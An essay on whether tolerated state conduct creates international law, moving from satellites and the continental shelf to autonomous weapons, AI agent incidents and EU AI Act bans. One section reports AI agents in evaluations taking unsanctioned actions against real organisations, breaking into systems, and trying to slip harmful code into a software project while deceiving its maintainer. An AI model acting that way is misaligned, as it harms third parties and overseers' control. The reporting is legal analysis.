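The Soviet Union began testing weapons against target satellites in 1968, and an American fighter destroyed a satellite with a missile in 1985. For decades other governments mostly tolerated such tests. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites and left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, many of which will stay in orbit for decades. The United States destroyed a satellite in 2008 and India did so in 2019. When Russia destroyed one in November 2021, astronauts and cosmonauts on the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules. Governments criticised these tests more often as dangerous than as illegal, since the Outer Space Treaty does not prohibit such missiles.

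In April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles, which climb straight to their target without entering orbit. More than thirty other states have since made the same commitment, though most of them had no such weapon to test.

On 7 December 2022, the UN General Assembly adopted *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. The resolution called on every state to join those that had committed not to conduct such tests. According to *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*, China and Russia voted against it and India abstained. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites in this way, only the United States voted in favour. Foye and Rosa Hernández (2022) point out in *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*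 that the resolution is not legally binding. The General Assembly described the commitment as "an urgent, initial measure".

States have not yet agreed on a binding ban on destructive anti-satellite tests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026), Matt Korda and Nivedita Raju describe how delegations divided at UN talks that July. Some wanted a treaty against destructive tests. Others thought this too narrow because it would leave out weapons based in space and the development and use of anti-satellite missiles.

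Missile defence is a further obstacle, because an interceptor built to hit a warhead can also hit a satellite. Korda and Raju say that a missile that can carry a payload 2,000 km across the ground can typically lift it to an altitude of about 1,000 km, high enough to reach many satellites. A satellite is often the easier target, since it follows a predictable path and does not release decoys. Governments that want missile defences therefore worry that limits on anti-satellite weapons would also restrict their interceptors. Korda and Raju answer that a ban could cover only tests that create debris, which have little military value. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a state can still practise by aiming at an empty point in space.

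The American restraint is also easy to reverse. The United States has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008 but has never put that restraint into statute, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, published in October 2026. CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reported that the United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it was operating weapons in orbit. In December an American military official confirmed that China had tested a weapon in space, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* (2026). The 2022 resolution does not cover weapons stationed in orbit, and China had voted against it. Many governments have stopped tolerating tests that create debris, but the states that carry out these tests have not accepted a prohibition.

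### The claim to the continental shelf

The continental shelf is the shallow seabed next to a coast. Before 1945 most of it lay under the high seas, where no state had exclusive rights. In the White House's *1945 US Presidential Proclamation No. 2667* (1945), issued on 28 September, President Harry Truman claimed the resources of the shelf off the American coast, citing a worldwide need for new sources of petroleum. He also declared that the waters above would remain high seas, open to navigation by everyone.

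Other governments copied the claim. The American Branch of the International Law Association's *Subsoil of the Sea* (1950) lists fifteen states and territories with official claims or agreements, including Mexico, Chile, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. A few were older than Truman's, since Britain and Venezuela had divided the seabed of the Gulf of Paria in 1942. Scharf writes in *Accelerated Formation of Customary International Law* (2014) that half the world's coastal states had made similar claims within five years. That seems high compared with the 1950 list, but such claims were clearly spreading.

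The committee that compiled the list found a "total absence of objection from any State" to Truman's claim and concluded that the shelf rule was already law. Some members of the association thought this premature and wanted a treaty. The committee admitted that its conclusion was partly a prediction about what states would do. The British jurist Hersch Lauterpacht was bolder, declaring in 1950 that the rule was virtually "instant custom" (Scharf 2013, *The Truman Proclamation on the Continental Shelf*).

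The prediction came true. In 1951 the International Law Commission drafted articles that agreed with Truman's main idea but set no definite outer limit, according to the American Branch of the International Law Association (1952). States adopted a convention on the continental shelf in 1958. In the North Sea cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice accepted the basic right to the shelf as customary law.

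Silence about the continental shelf is much better evidence of consent than silence about Sputnik, because the same governments protested bigger claims in the same years. In 1947 Chile and Peru claimed the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles. Records from a later ICJ case (2010) include a British protest to Chile on 6 February 1948 and an American note on 2 July. When Chile, Peru and Ecuador made the claim together in 1952, the United States protested again. Foreign ministries were clearly paying attention, and they objected when a claim threatened fishing or shipping. Despite these protests, the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention gives coastal states control of fishing and other resources out to 200 miles, but not full sovereignty, and foreign ships may still pass.

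### What separates the cases?

Scharf attributes the quick acceptance of the law of the continental shelf and of space to "Grotian Moments", named after the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. In his view, customary law can form quickly, and with less practice than usual, when technology or politics changes so much that states urgently need a rule. This helps explain the speed but not why the rule was permissive, because governments moved to restrict other new technologies, including aircraft, hydrogen bombs and anti-satellite missiles.

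The differences between the cases are more useful here:

| Conduct | Who benefited | Visible harm | Could others detect and stop it? | Substitute | Cost of giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiting over other countries | Both launching powers, later many states | None at first | Could detect it, could not stop it | None for most uses | Very high |
| Unrestricted flight by foreign aircraft | Aviators and, in war, enemy forces | Bombing and spying | Could often do both | Flights by agreement | Low |
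| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | A few nuclear powers | Fallout | Could detect them, could not stop them | Underground tests | Low for the leading powers |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests | Four states | Debris that endangers all satellites | Could detect them, could not stop them | Tests that miss on purpose | Fairly low, apart from worries about missile defence |
| National control of the shelf | Most coastal states | Little | Naval powers could have resisted | None for offshore oil | High |

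Free orbit and claims to the continental shelf gained acceptance partly because powerful states shared the benefits, but a shared benefit was not enough to protect nuclear testing in the atmosphere. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all wanted to test bombs. They gave up testing in the air once public opposition had made it politically difficult and they could do most of the same work underground. France and China, whose programmes were less advanced, stayed out of the test ban treaty.

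Being able to stop the conduct matters mainly when one state wants to forbid it alone. The Dutch could close their airspace in 1914 because they had guns that could reach an aircraft. No one could have prevented a Soviet nuclear test in 1963, so a ban needed Soviet agreement. Each side still had to be able to detect the other's tests, since neither would have accepted a ban that the other could break in secret.

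The cases seem to differ most clearly in whether the conduct had a substitute. An airline can negotiate a route, and a government can test an interceptor without hitting anything. A satellite in low orbit has no such alternative, so a rule requiring every country's consent to overflight would have ended most spaceflight, including the proposing government's own.

Visible harm also made it easier to change the rule. Fallout and debris injured or endangered people whose governments had no part in the tests, and debris threatens the satellites of the state that creates it. Sputnik caused no comparable damage that protesters could cite. These conclusions are tentative because there are only five cases, and they differ in too many ways to separate the effect of each condition.

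### If an American satellite had flown first

In 1955, American planners worried that Moscow might protest against their satellite. Sputnik orbited first and removed that problem, so nobody knows how the Soviet government would have responded. The first American satellite probably would not have tested the Soviet position anyway. In the orbit the planners favoured, a satellite launched from Florida in 1956 or 1957 would have crossed India, Mexico and southern China but stayed just south of Soviet territory.

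China might therefore have been more likely to protest, because it had complained about the American balloons and had no satellite of its own to defend. But there was no known protest when Explorer 1 and Vanguard 1 crossed southern China in 1958, and Lyon wrote in 1961 that nobody had publicly objected to satellites crossing national territory. By 1958 China had already celebrated Sputnik, so complaining about an American satellite would have been awkward.

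Suppose instead that the first American satellite had flown over the Soviet Union. Moscow had protested against the balloons and the U-2 in 1956. Soviet officials also had good reason to distrust another American project presented as part of the International Geophysical Year, because the balloons had used the same cover story. They knew the legal argument too. Lyon records that on 18 October 1957 Moscow Radio reported that three Swedish newspapers had accused satellites of violating air sovereignty. Soviet diplomats could have made that argument more easily against another country's satellite.

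The evidence that Moscow would not have protested against an American satellite is stronger, because it concerns Soviet behaviour towards satellites. According to the Air University history, the Soviet Union announced a commission on interplanetary communications in April 1955 and referred to a satellite programme. After the White House announced an American satellite that July, Moscow had more than two years to object and is not known to have done so. A protest would have given other states an argument against Soviet satellites.

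The balloons had also caused practical trouble that a satellite would not, leading Czechoslovak and Belgian airlines to cancel flights. The Soviet government made no formal protest against the American satellites that later crossed its territory. Lyon cautioned that it might have been keeping objections to itself, as he thought it had done for years with the U-2.

A formal Soviet protest against a small scientific satellite seems unlikely. Soviet delegates would more probably have attacked American military plans at the United Nations, and they might have reserved their position on later satellites. A protest would have been much more likely if the first satellite had carried a camera and the Soviet government had known about it.

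### Did the rule need silence?

Even if Moscow had protested, the objection would probably not have lasted. The Soviet Union was close to launching its own satellites and would then have had to withdraw the protest or explain why its satellites needed no permission. Britain's reservation about air sovereignty in 1914 likewise lasted only until its interests changed.

The Soviet Union had more reason than any other country to stop reconnaissance from orbit, and it campaigned openly against spy satellites for several years without success. Simple overflight faced far less opposition, so it would presumably have survived a protest too, although the Soviet campaign is only a partial test of this.

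Lyon doubted that principle had much to do with such freedoms. He attributed freedom of navigation at sea to "the practical impossibility of keeping the seas private" and expected the same in space. By 1960 the Italian delegate to the UN Security Council and the delegate from the government on Taiwan had gone further and said that satellites had made air sovereignty more or less a myth. They exaggerated, since states could still shoot down aircraft. Impossibility also can't fully explain the freedom to orbit. No state could stop Soviet nuclear tests by force, yet the Soviet Union agreed by treaty in August 1963 to end those in the atmosphere. The two superpowers could have restricted satellites by treaty that year too, if both had wanted to.

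Both powers' interest in orbiting freely therefore seems to have mattered most. The lack of any means to stop a satellite came second, because it kept other countries from closing space on their own while that shared interest developed. The absence of protest mattered least, though it probably made the rule easier to establish. If several governments had protested in 1957, the UN committee could hardly have reported two years later that countries throughout the world had treated the flights as permissible. The launching powers might then have had to offer something in return, perhaps advance notice of launches or limits on photography.

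## Does tolerating AI deployments today give them legal standing between states?

Tolerating AI deployments has given them little legal standing between states so far. Automated air defence is a possible exception, because armed forces have operated it openly for decades and few governments have objected. No published work seems to apply the Sputnik precedent or the law of acquiescence to AI. These conclusions therefore come from applying the general rules to recent events, and a court could well disagree.

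Legal work on AI has mostly addressed other questions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses precaution and human rights law to argue that states must act against potentially severe risks to human health, even without conclusive evidence of how likely they are. It argues that this duty would help to justify restrictions on AI development if anyone challenged them under international law. On that view, a government's earlier tolerance would hardly matter. Azaria's *State Silence as Acceptance* (2024) is closer to the question. It defends a "presumption of acceptance" when states stay silent, but it concerns silence in general. A better explanation for the silence normally rebuts such a presumption, and governments have several for their silence about AI.

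### Whose conduct counts?

Customary law comes from what states do. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, the conduct of companies does not create custom, though it may help in assessing how states behave. A chatbot that an American company offers in a hundred countries is therefore not American state practice. Its use matters between states only if a government runs the system, directs the company or responds to the company's conduct. A country that lets the chatbot operate also keeps its power to regulate what happens on its territory.

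Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, and requires them to authorise and supervise those companies. No treaty makes states responsible in the same way for their AI companies.

A state can still become responsible by doing nothing. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. If a government knew that a company's AI agents kept breaking into foreign computers and did not intervene, the affected states could complain about its inaction. If they kept quiet, their silence might eventually count against them. But governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks.

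### How armed forces reduced the human role

Weapons are a closer parallel to satellites than chatbots are, because governments operate them. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that armed forces have already lowered the accepted standard of human control over the use of force. Bode and Huelss began this argument in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), where they objected that scholars who study how norms arise pay too much attention to what governments say in debates and too little to what governments do. A norm here is a shared idea of appropriate behaviour, which may or may not be law.

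Bode's main case is air defence. In a typical system, radar detects an approaching object, and a computer classifies it and estimates how dangerous it is. Depending on the setting, the crew must approve the shot or has a short time to stop it. The crew is formally in charge, but its decision depends on the computer's classification, which it may have no time to check. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode 2021) presents a report by Bode and Tom Watts, who catalogued 28 air defence systems and analysed their best-known failures. They concluded that decades of developing, testing and using these systems had gradually reduced human control in particular situations.

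In one of the failures, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Other systems have hit their own side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile.

The argument also applies to weapons used for attack, such as loitering munitions, which are expendable drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target. Armed forces have used them in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine. Bode and Watts (2023) argue in *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* that these weapons set "problematic precedents" for human control. An operator usually approves the strike, but Bode cites reports in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency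 in the Military Domain* that the Ukrainian army uses some of these munitions without human approval in the final stage of flight.

Much of the evidence is indirect, since armed forces rarely publish how their crews work. According to *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, a European Research Council article about the research, Bode's team combines public documents with informal conversations and compares military systems with better-documented civilian ones that use much the same technology. The researchers cannot observe military exercises directly, especially in Russia and China. Bode found that major failures made people more willing to talk and led to more reports. This probably biases the evidence, because accidents produce more documents than engagements in which the crew checked the target properly. The cases show that human control was sometimes weak, but they are less reliable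 evidence of how often.

The airliner case could also suggest too much human discretion rather than too little, since Iran's civil aviation authority blamed a misaligned radar and an operator who fired without waiting for approval. Bode and Watts could reply that an operator who trusts a wrong display has little real control over the decision to fire.

It is less clear that accepting automated air defence means accepting automated attacks on people. A crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, and the missile has nobody on board, so a government could easily approve of automation there and reject it elsewhere. American officials could also object to the word "lowered", because the United States has never accepted "meaningful human control" as the standard. Its own policy standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment".

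Even if Bode is right about the trend, the trend has not necessarily changed the law. In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode distinguishes "state practice" in the legal sense from a broader set of practices that shape a normative order separate from international law. An army that designs a weapon and trains its crew can change what officers regard as normal without claiming any legal right.

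Bode's account of diplomacy nevertheless resembles an argument from silence. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, notes that governments discuss autonomous weapons as a future problem, although weapons already include autonomous technologies. In a lecture described in the Asser Institute's *Which practices shape norms*, she argued that diplomats had mostly ignored the reduced standard of control, had occasionally endorsed it, and had validated it without examining what it involved. A lawyer would need more than this, because governments that overlook a practice have not accepted it as law.

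### What have governments said about autonomous weapons?

Governments have been much more vocal about weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. They have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Decisions under the convention require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the military powers that opposed a mandate to negotiate.

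The parties instead gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

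Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on that side in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes them as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war, already governs autonomous technologies.

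These statements differ from a protest because a government that asks for a new protocol may be admitting that existing law does not forbid the weapons. When the Soviet Union protested against American balloons in 1956, it accused the United States of breaking existing law. Many governments at the conference came close to admitting that existing law falls short when they said the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. To preserve its position more fully, a government would have to add that it already regards some of these weapons as unlawful and wants the treaty to make the rule clearer.

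The statements still make it very hard to infer that other states have accepted autonomous weapons as lawful. Enough opposition can prevent a customary rule from forming, and nearly a hundred states would surely be enough. The United States and Russia therefore can't credibly claim that custom gives them a right to use weapons without human control. But they may not need such a right, because under the Lotus case they can argue that no rule prohibits these weapons as long as each attack complies with the laws of war. States could still agree on a prohibition, but it would bind only those that joined it, and the CCW's consensus rule lets the states that build the weapons delay it while they keep deploying them.

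Most diplomatic opposition to automated weapons concerns newer systems. Older air defence systems have been in service for decades without comparable opposition. If silence has helped make any automated use of force acceptable between states, it is probably automated air defence.

### Agents on other people's systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Agents can reach computers abroad as easily as nearby ones, and in 2026 several did so without permission. The most legally relevant case is British, because a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), was running the agents. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models for dangerous abilities.

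AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused to approve the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm.

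AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes repeating the test in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

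Most of the other incidents happened at companies. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

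On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious actions on outside websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. The company told the agencies and briefed the White House. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems. The government, the company and the websites were all American, so the episode involved no claim between countries.

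### Did any government call it a breach of sovereignty?

No government seems to have publicly called any of these incidents a violation of its sovereignty. The strongest official response has come from the European Commission, which has treated them as possible breaches of the EU's AI Act by the two companies. A Reuters story from 1 August, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (ARY News, 2026), reported that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both. The Commission sent formal requests for information in the autumn because it considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026).

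On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the act covers incidents during testing. Any proceedings would enforce European rules against two companies and would not accuse the United States or Britain of anything.

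Governments may have avoided the word "sovereignty" partly because they disagree about what it means for computers. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said that current international law had no specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. In 2024 the African Union took nearly the opposite position, declaring that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another state's territory is unlawful. The disagreement resembles the one in 1957 over whether airspace sovereignty covered satellites.

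*Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities* argues that lawyers can close such gaps only by finding state practice, accepted as law, that applies to the new activity, not by interpreting an old customary rule more broadly. If so, how governments respond to the first cases matters a good deal.

The law would also have to deal with conduct nobody intended. AISI is part of the British state, and a state normally answers for what its bodies do, even when officials exceed their instructions. An agent is a tool rather than an official, but that hardly helps Britain, since AISI chose to run the agents and connect them to the internet. It is harder to say whether the agents' actions broke a particular rule. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, warns that states are adding AI to their cyber operations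 while how the models work internally often remains obscure. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, examines intention and causation for the gravest case, an AI system that uses force, which is far more serious than anything AISI's agents did.

### Would silence about AI count as acceptance?

Silence has legal weight only if governments know about the conduct, and secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI deployments than it was for Sputnik. Lawyers already disagree about what silence means in the case of computer espionage. The American scholar Michael Schmitt finds it implausible that stealing data from foreign networks violates sovereignty, because states do it so often and the legal condemnation is "so muted". Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why silence isn't always golden* quotes this view and rejects it, arguing that states keep their espionage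 secret, so other states cannot react and "their silence says nothing about the legality of that practice".

The rejection is more convincing for a particular operation than for espionage in general. Governments know that others spy on their networks and could object to that without naming a culprit, but they can't accept a specific method they have never heard of.

The same applies to air defence. Any foreign ministry can learn that another country owns Patriot batteries, but it usually can't find out how long the crew has to check a target or how often the crew overrides the computer. Bode's team needed years of research to reconstruct part of that information, and diplomats are unlikely to have done such research. Governments have therefore accepted the existence of automated air defence more clearly than any particular level of human control.

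A government can hardly accept an intrusion on its territory before it knows that one took place, and even the developers of AI agents have been slow to find out. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, came to light only in August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then scanned roughly 481 million more widely chosen transcripts and found no others as serious. It told the affected organisations, but when it reported its less serious cases in October, it did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. That month, the European Commission was still asking whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

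Doubtful attribution makes this worse. Radio amateurs could track Sputnik, and the Soviet Union announced that it had launched the satellite. An AI agent's intrusion may look like ordinary hacking, and the victim may not learn whether a criminal, a company or a government was behind it. Only a government's conduct could help create customary law, so a state that cannot tell who was responsible does not know whether it has anything to protest about. AISI's incident is unusual because a government body published an account of its own agents' behaviour.

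Once a government has this information, it can react fairly easily. It can send a diplomatic note, as it could have done in 1957, and it can regulate or investigate the company, which was not possible with a Soviet satellite. These extra options may partly explain the lack of legal protest. The European Commission has little reason to argue with Washington about sovereignty when it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales. Smaller states have fewer options, and many depend on the same American companies for their AI services.

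Whether a government has an interest that calls for a response depends on the case. It clearly does when an airliner carrying its citizens is shot down. In 2023 Britain, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice over an airliner shot down near Tehran. Their case concerns the attack and Iran's handling of it, and does not depend on how much of the decision to fire was automated. States tend to object to the harm rather than the weapon's design, so their silence about the design is weak evidence that they accept it. They can also have political reasons for silence. Governments that support Ukraine, for example, would be reluctant to question its use of loitering munitions to defend itself.

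The agents did much less harm. AISI reported no harm, and Anthropic described the effects of its October cases as minimal. But unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in many countries, which makes it harder to dismiss than Sputnik, a small metal sphere hundreds of kilometres overhead. If a foreign government admitted to such access and the affected state did not respond, that state's silence would mean more than silence about Sputnik did.

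Automated air defence has a decades-long record, similar in length to the British and Thai silences that the International Court of Justice held against those countries. But the companies and AISI first disclosed their incidents in July and August 2026, so other governments have had less than five months to respond, less than a third of the fifteen months between Sputnik's launch and the end of 1958. The Commission has not yet finished its questions.

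The evidence about legal belief is mixed. Russia has argued publicly that existing law covers autonomous weapons, and armed forces that deploy air defences presumably regard them as lawful. Other governments' silence about those defences could therefore support a narrow permission to automate defence against aircraft and missiles. The demands for a treaty make it much harder to show general acceptance of loitering munitions that attack without approval.

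No government has claimed a right to let agents enter foreign systems. AISI called its agents' actions unsanctioned, notified the people affected and tightened its controls. China similarly treated its balloon's crossing in 2023 as an accident. A state cannot easily base a legal right on conduct it has disowned. If a government deliberately sent such agents abroad, admitted it and maintained that the law allowed it, it would be risky for other governments not to respond.

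## Can a later red line remove an AI practice that was tolerated?

A government can usually ban an AI practice on its own territory, no matter how long it has tolerated the practice. For example, the European Union's ban on apps that generate fake nude images of real people took effect on 2 December 2026. Banning a practice between states is harder, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. In debates about AI, such a ban is often called a red line, meaning that it prohibits a specified behaviour or use without weighing each case on its merits.

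Tolerating a practice can make a later red line harder to draw in three ways. The law may protect the practice, for example by exempting systems that were on the market before a rule took effect. People may come to depend on it, as when companies build products on one model or armies plan around a weapon. Governments may define the red line so that existing practice falls outside it. The EU, for instance, has banned AI that reads emotions in workplaces and schools, but not at borders.

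### European bans on systems already in use

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans the sale or use of certain kinds of AI in the EU, including AI that harmfully manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 to new systems and to existing ones that had been lawful until then.

The original list did not cover "nudification" apps. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes how Commission staff found this gap by examining 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 and selecting about 30 per cent for closer study. Roughly two-thirds of those selected concerned practices that Article 5 covered or might need to cover, such as sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. The Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not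 apply because the apps do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. Other laws, including criminal law, could still apply.

Governments were slow to act on this. In May 2025, most of the member states present at a Commission consultation saw no need to change the list. A new ban was later proposed as part of a package of amendments. Comments circulated by the Council of the European Union show that Ireland supported the ban, while Finland objected that it would delay the package and make the law less predictable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, included the ban and gave companies just over four months to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

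The legislators gave the "deployment and widespread use" of these systems as a reason for the ban, whereas in customary law, widespread conduct that nobody opposes can help to make a practice lawful. This was an easy case, though, because the apps had identifiable victims and few people were willing to defend the apps.

It is too early to tell how well the bans work. For the first eighteen months no enforcement rules applied to them, and in May 2026 member states were still choosing the authorities that would enforce them. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, its AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share the task. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, had completed its first inspections by September, as it announced in *Første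 tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). In October Euronews described the AI laboratories' hacking incidents as the first enforcement test of the EU's rules, but the incidents did not involve products on the prohibited list.

### Exemptions for systems already on the market

The EU was much more lenient with AI that it regulates but does not ban. The act classifies some uses as high-risk, including certain systems for hiring, policing and border control, and sets requirements for them. Article 111 gives existing systems more time to comply or exempts them altogether. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* contains the amended text.

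| Systems already on the market or in use | What the act requires |
|---|---|
| Practices on the original prohibited list | Stop by 2 February 2025 |
| Nudification and child abuse material | Stop by 2 December 2026 |
| Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video | Mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Comply by 2 August 2030 |
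| Parts of certain large EU databases | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems | Nothing, unless their design changes significantly |

The last exemption has no end date. A company that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling the same model as long as the design stays the same. The 2026 amendments widened the exemption by moving the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

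Suppose a company starts selling software for screening job applicants in November 2027. It could still sell the same design in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a rival that entered the market in January 2028 would have to meet them from the start. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old designs unchanged. In practice, companies may soon lose it because they update AI products often, but much depends on which updates count as significant.

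Through these exemptions, tolerance has given some existing systems legal protection against regulation, but not against a ban, because Article 111 applies "without prejudice" to Article 5. If the EU added applicant screening to the prohibited list, the company in the example could not rely on its exemption from the high-risk rules. The legislators could also repeal the exemption, though companies that had relied on it would probably object.

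### Bans drawn around existing practice

The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety purposes, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. In a 2025 public consultation that drew 547 responses, several respondents asked for a complete ban in sensitive settings such as migration. The European Commission saw no immediate need for one because it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules were failing to protect people's rights.

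That evidence could hardly have existed, since the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect. They will not apply to new emotion recognition systems until December 2027, and a border agency with an older system may have until August 2030 to comply. This is a permissive baseline, meaning that people have come to treat the conduct as allowed and anyone who wants to forbid it must justify the change. The Commission did, however, mark the question for further review. The ban may also be narrow mainly because legislators thought employees and pupils were least able to refuse, rather than because of existing practice.

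The nudification ban is also carefully limited. It applies to a company that offers an image generator if the system is meant for making such pictures, or if it foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. Makers of general image generators can therefore stay on the market if they take reasonable measures, such as filtering requests and correcting misuse. This seems sensible, because the same technical ability has many harmless uses. It also meant legislators did not have to confront the companies and users who depend on general image generators.

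The act does not cover military AI. When the Commission sorted its incidents, it excluded those involving military applications because they fall under member states' powers. A future treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly exempt existing automated air defences.

Changing the legal definition of a prohibited practice is easier than ending dependence on a tolerated one, at least where one legislature can change the definition. The EU's original red line did not cover nudification apps, and legislators extended it to them two years after adopting the AI Act.

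### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can remove a released AI model. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026).

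Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it disabled both models for everyone. *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for using it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers the result effectively a form of licensing.

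About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. He gave "appropriate safeguards" as the reason in a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic’s Mythos but major questions remain*. Both models were back on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, according to an October Lawfare article.

Lawyers doubted that the department had used the right law. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this application of export controls unprecedented because the order restricted mere use of a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the department had previously said potential access to such material was not a release. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to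 the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government has not published the order. These objections concern the government's authority and do not suggest that Anthropic had gained a right to keep the models available by releasing them.

The episode is weaker evidence about dependence. Lutnick gave safeguards as the reason for the quick restoration, so its speed doesn't show that important users needed the models. The models were also new, so customers had had little time to build on them, and they could use Anthropic's other models in the meantime. A government that tried to withdraw a system after hospitals or banks had relied on it for five years would face much stronger resistance.

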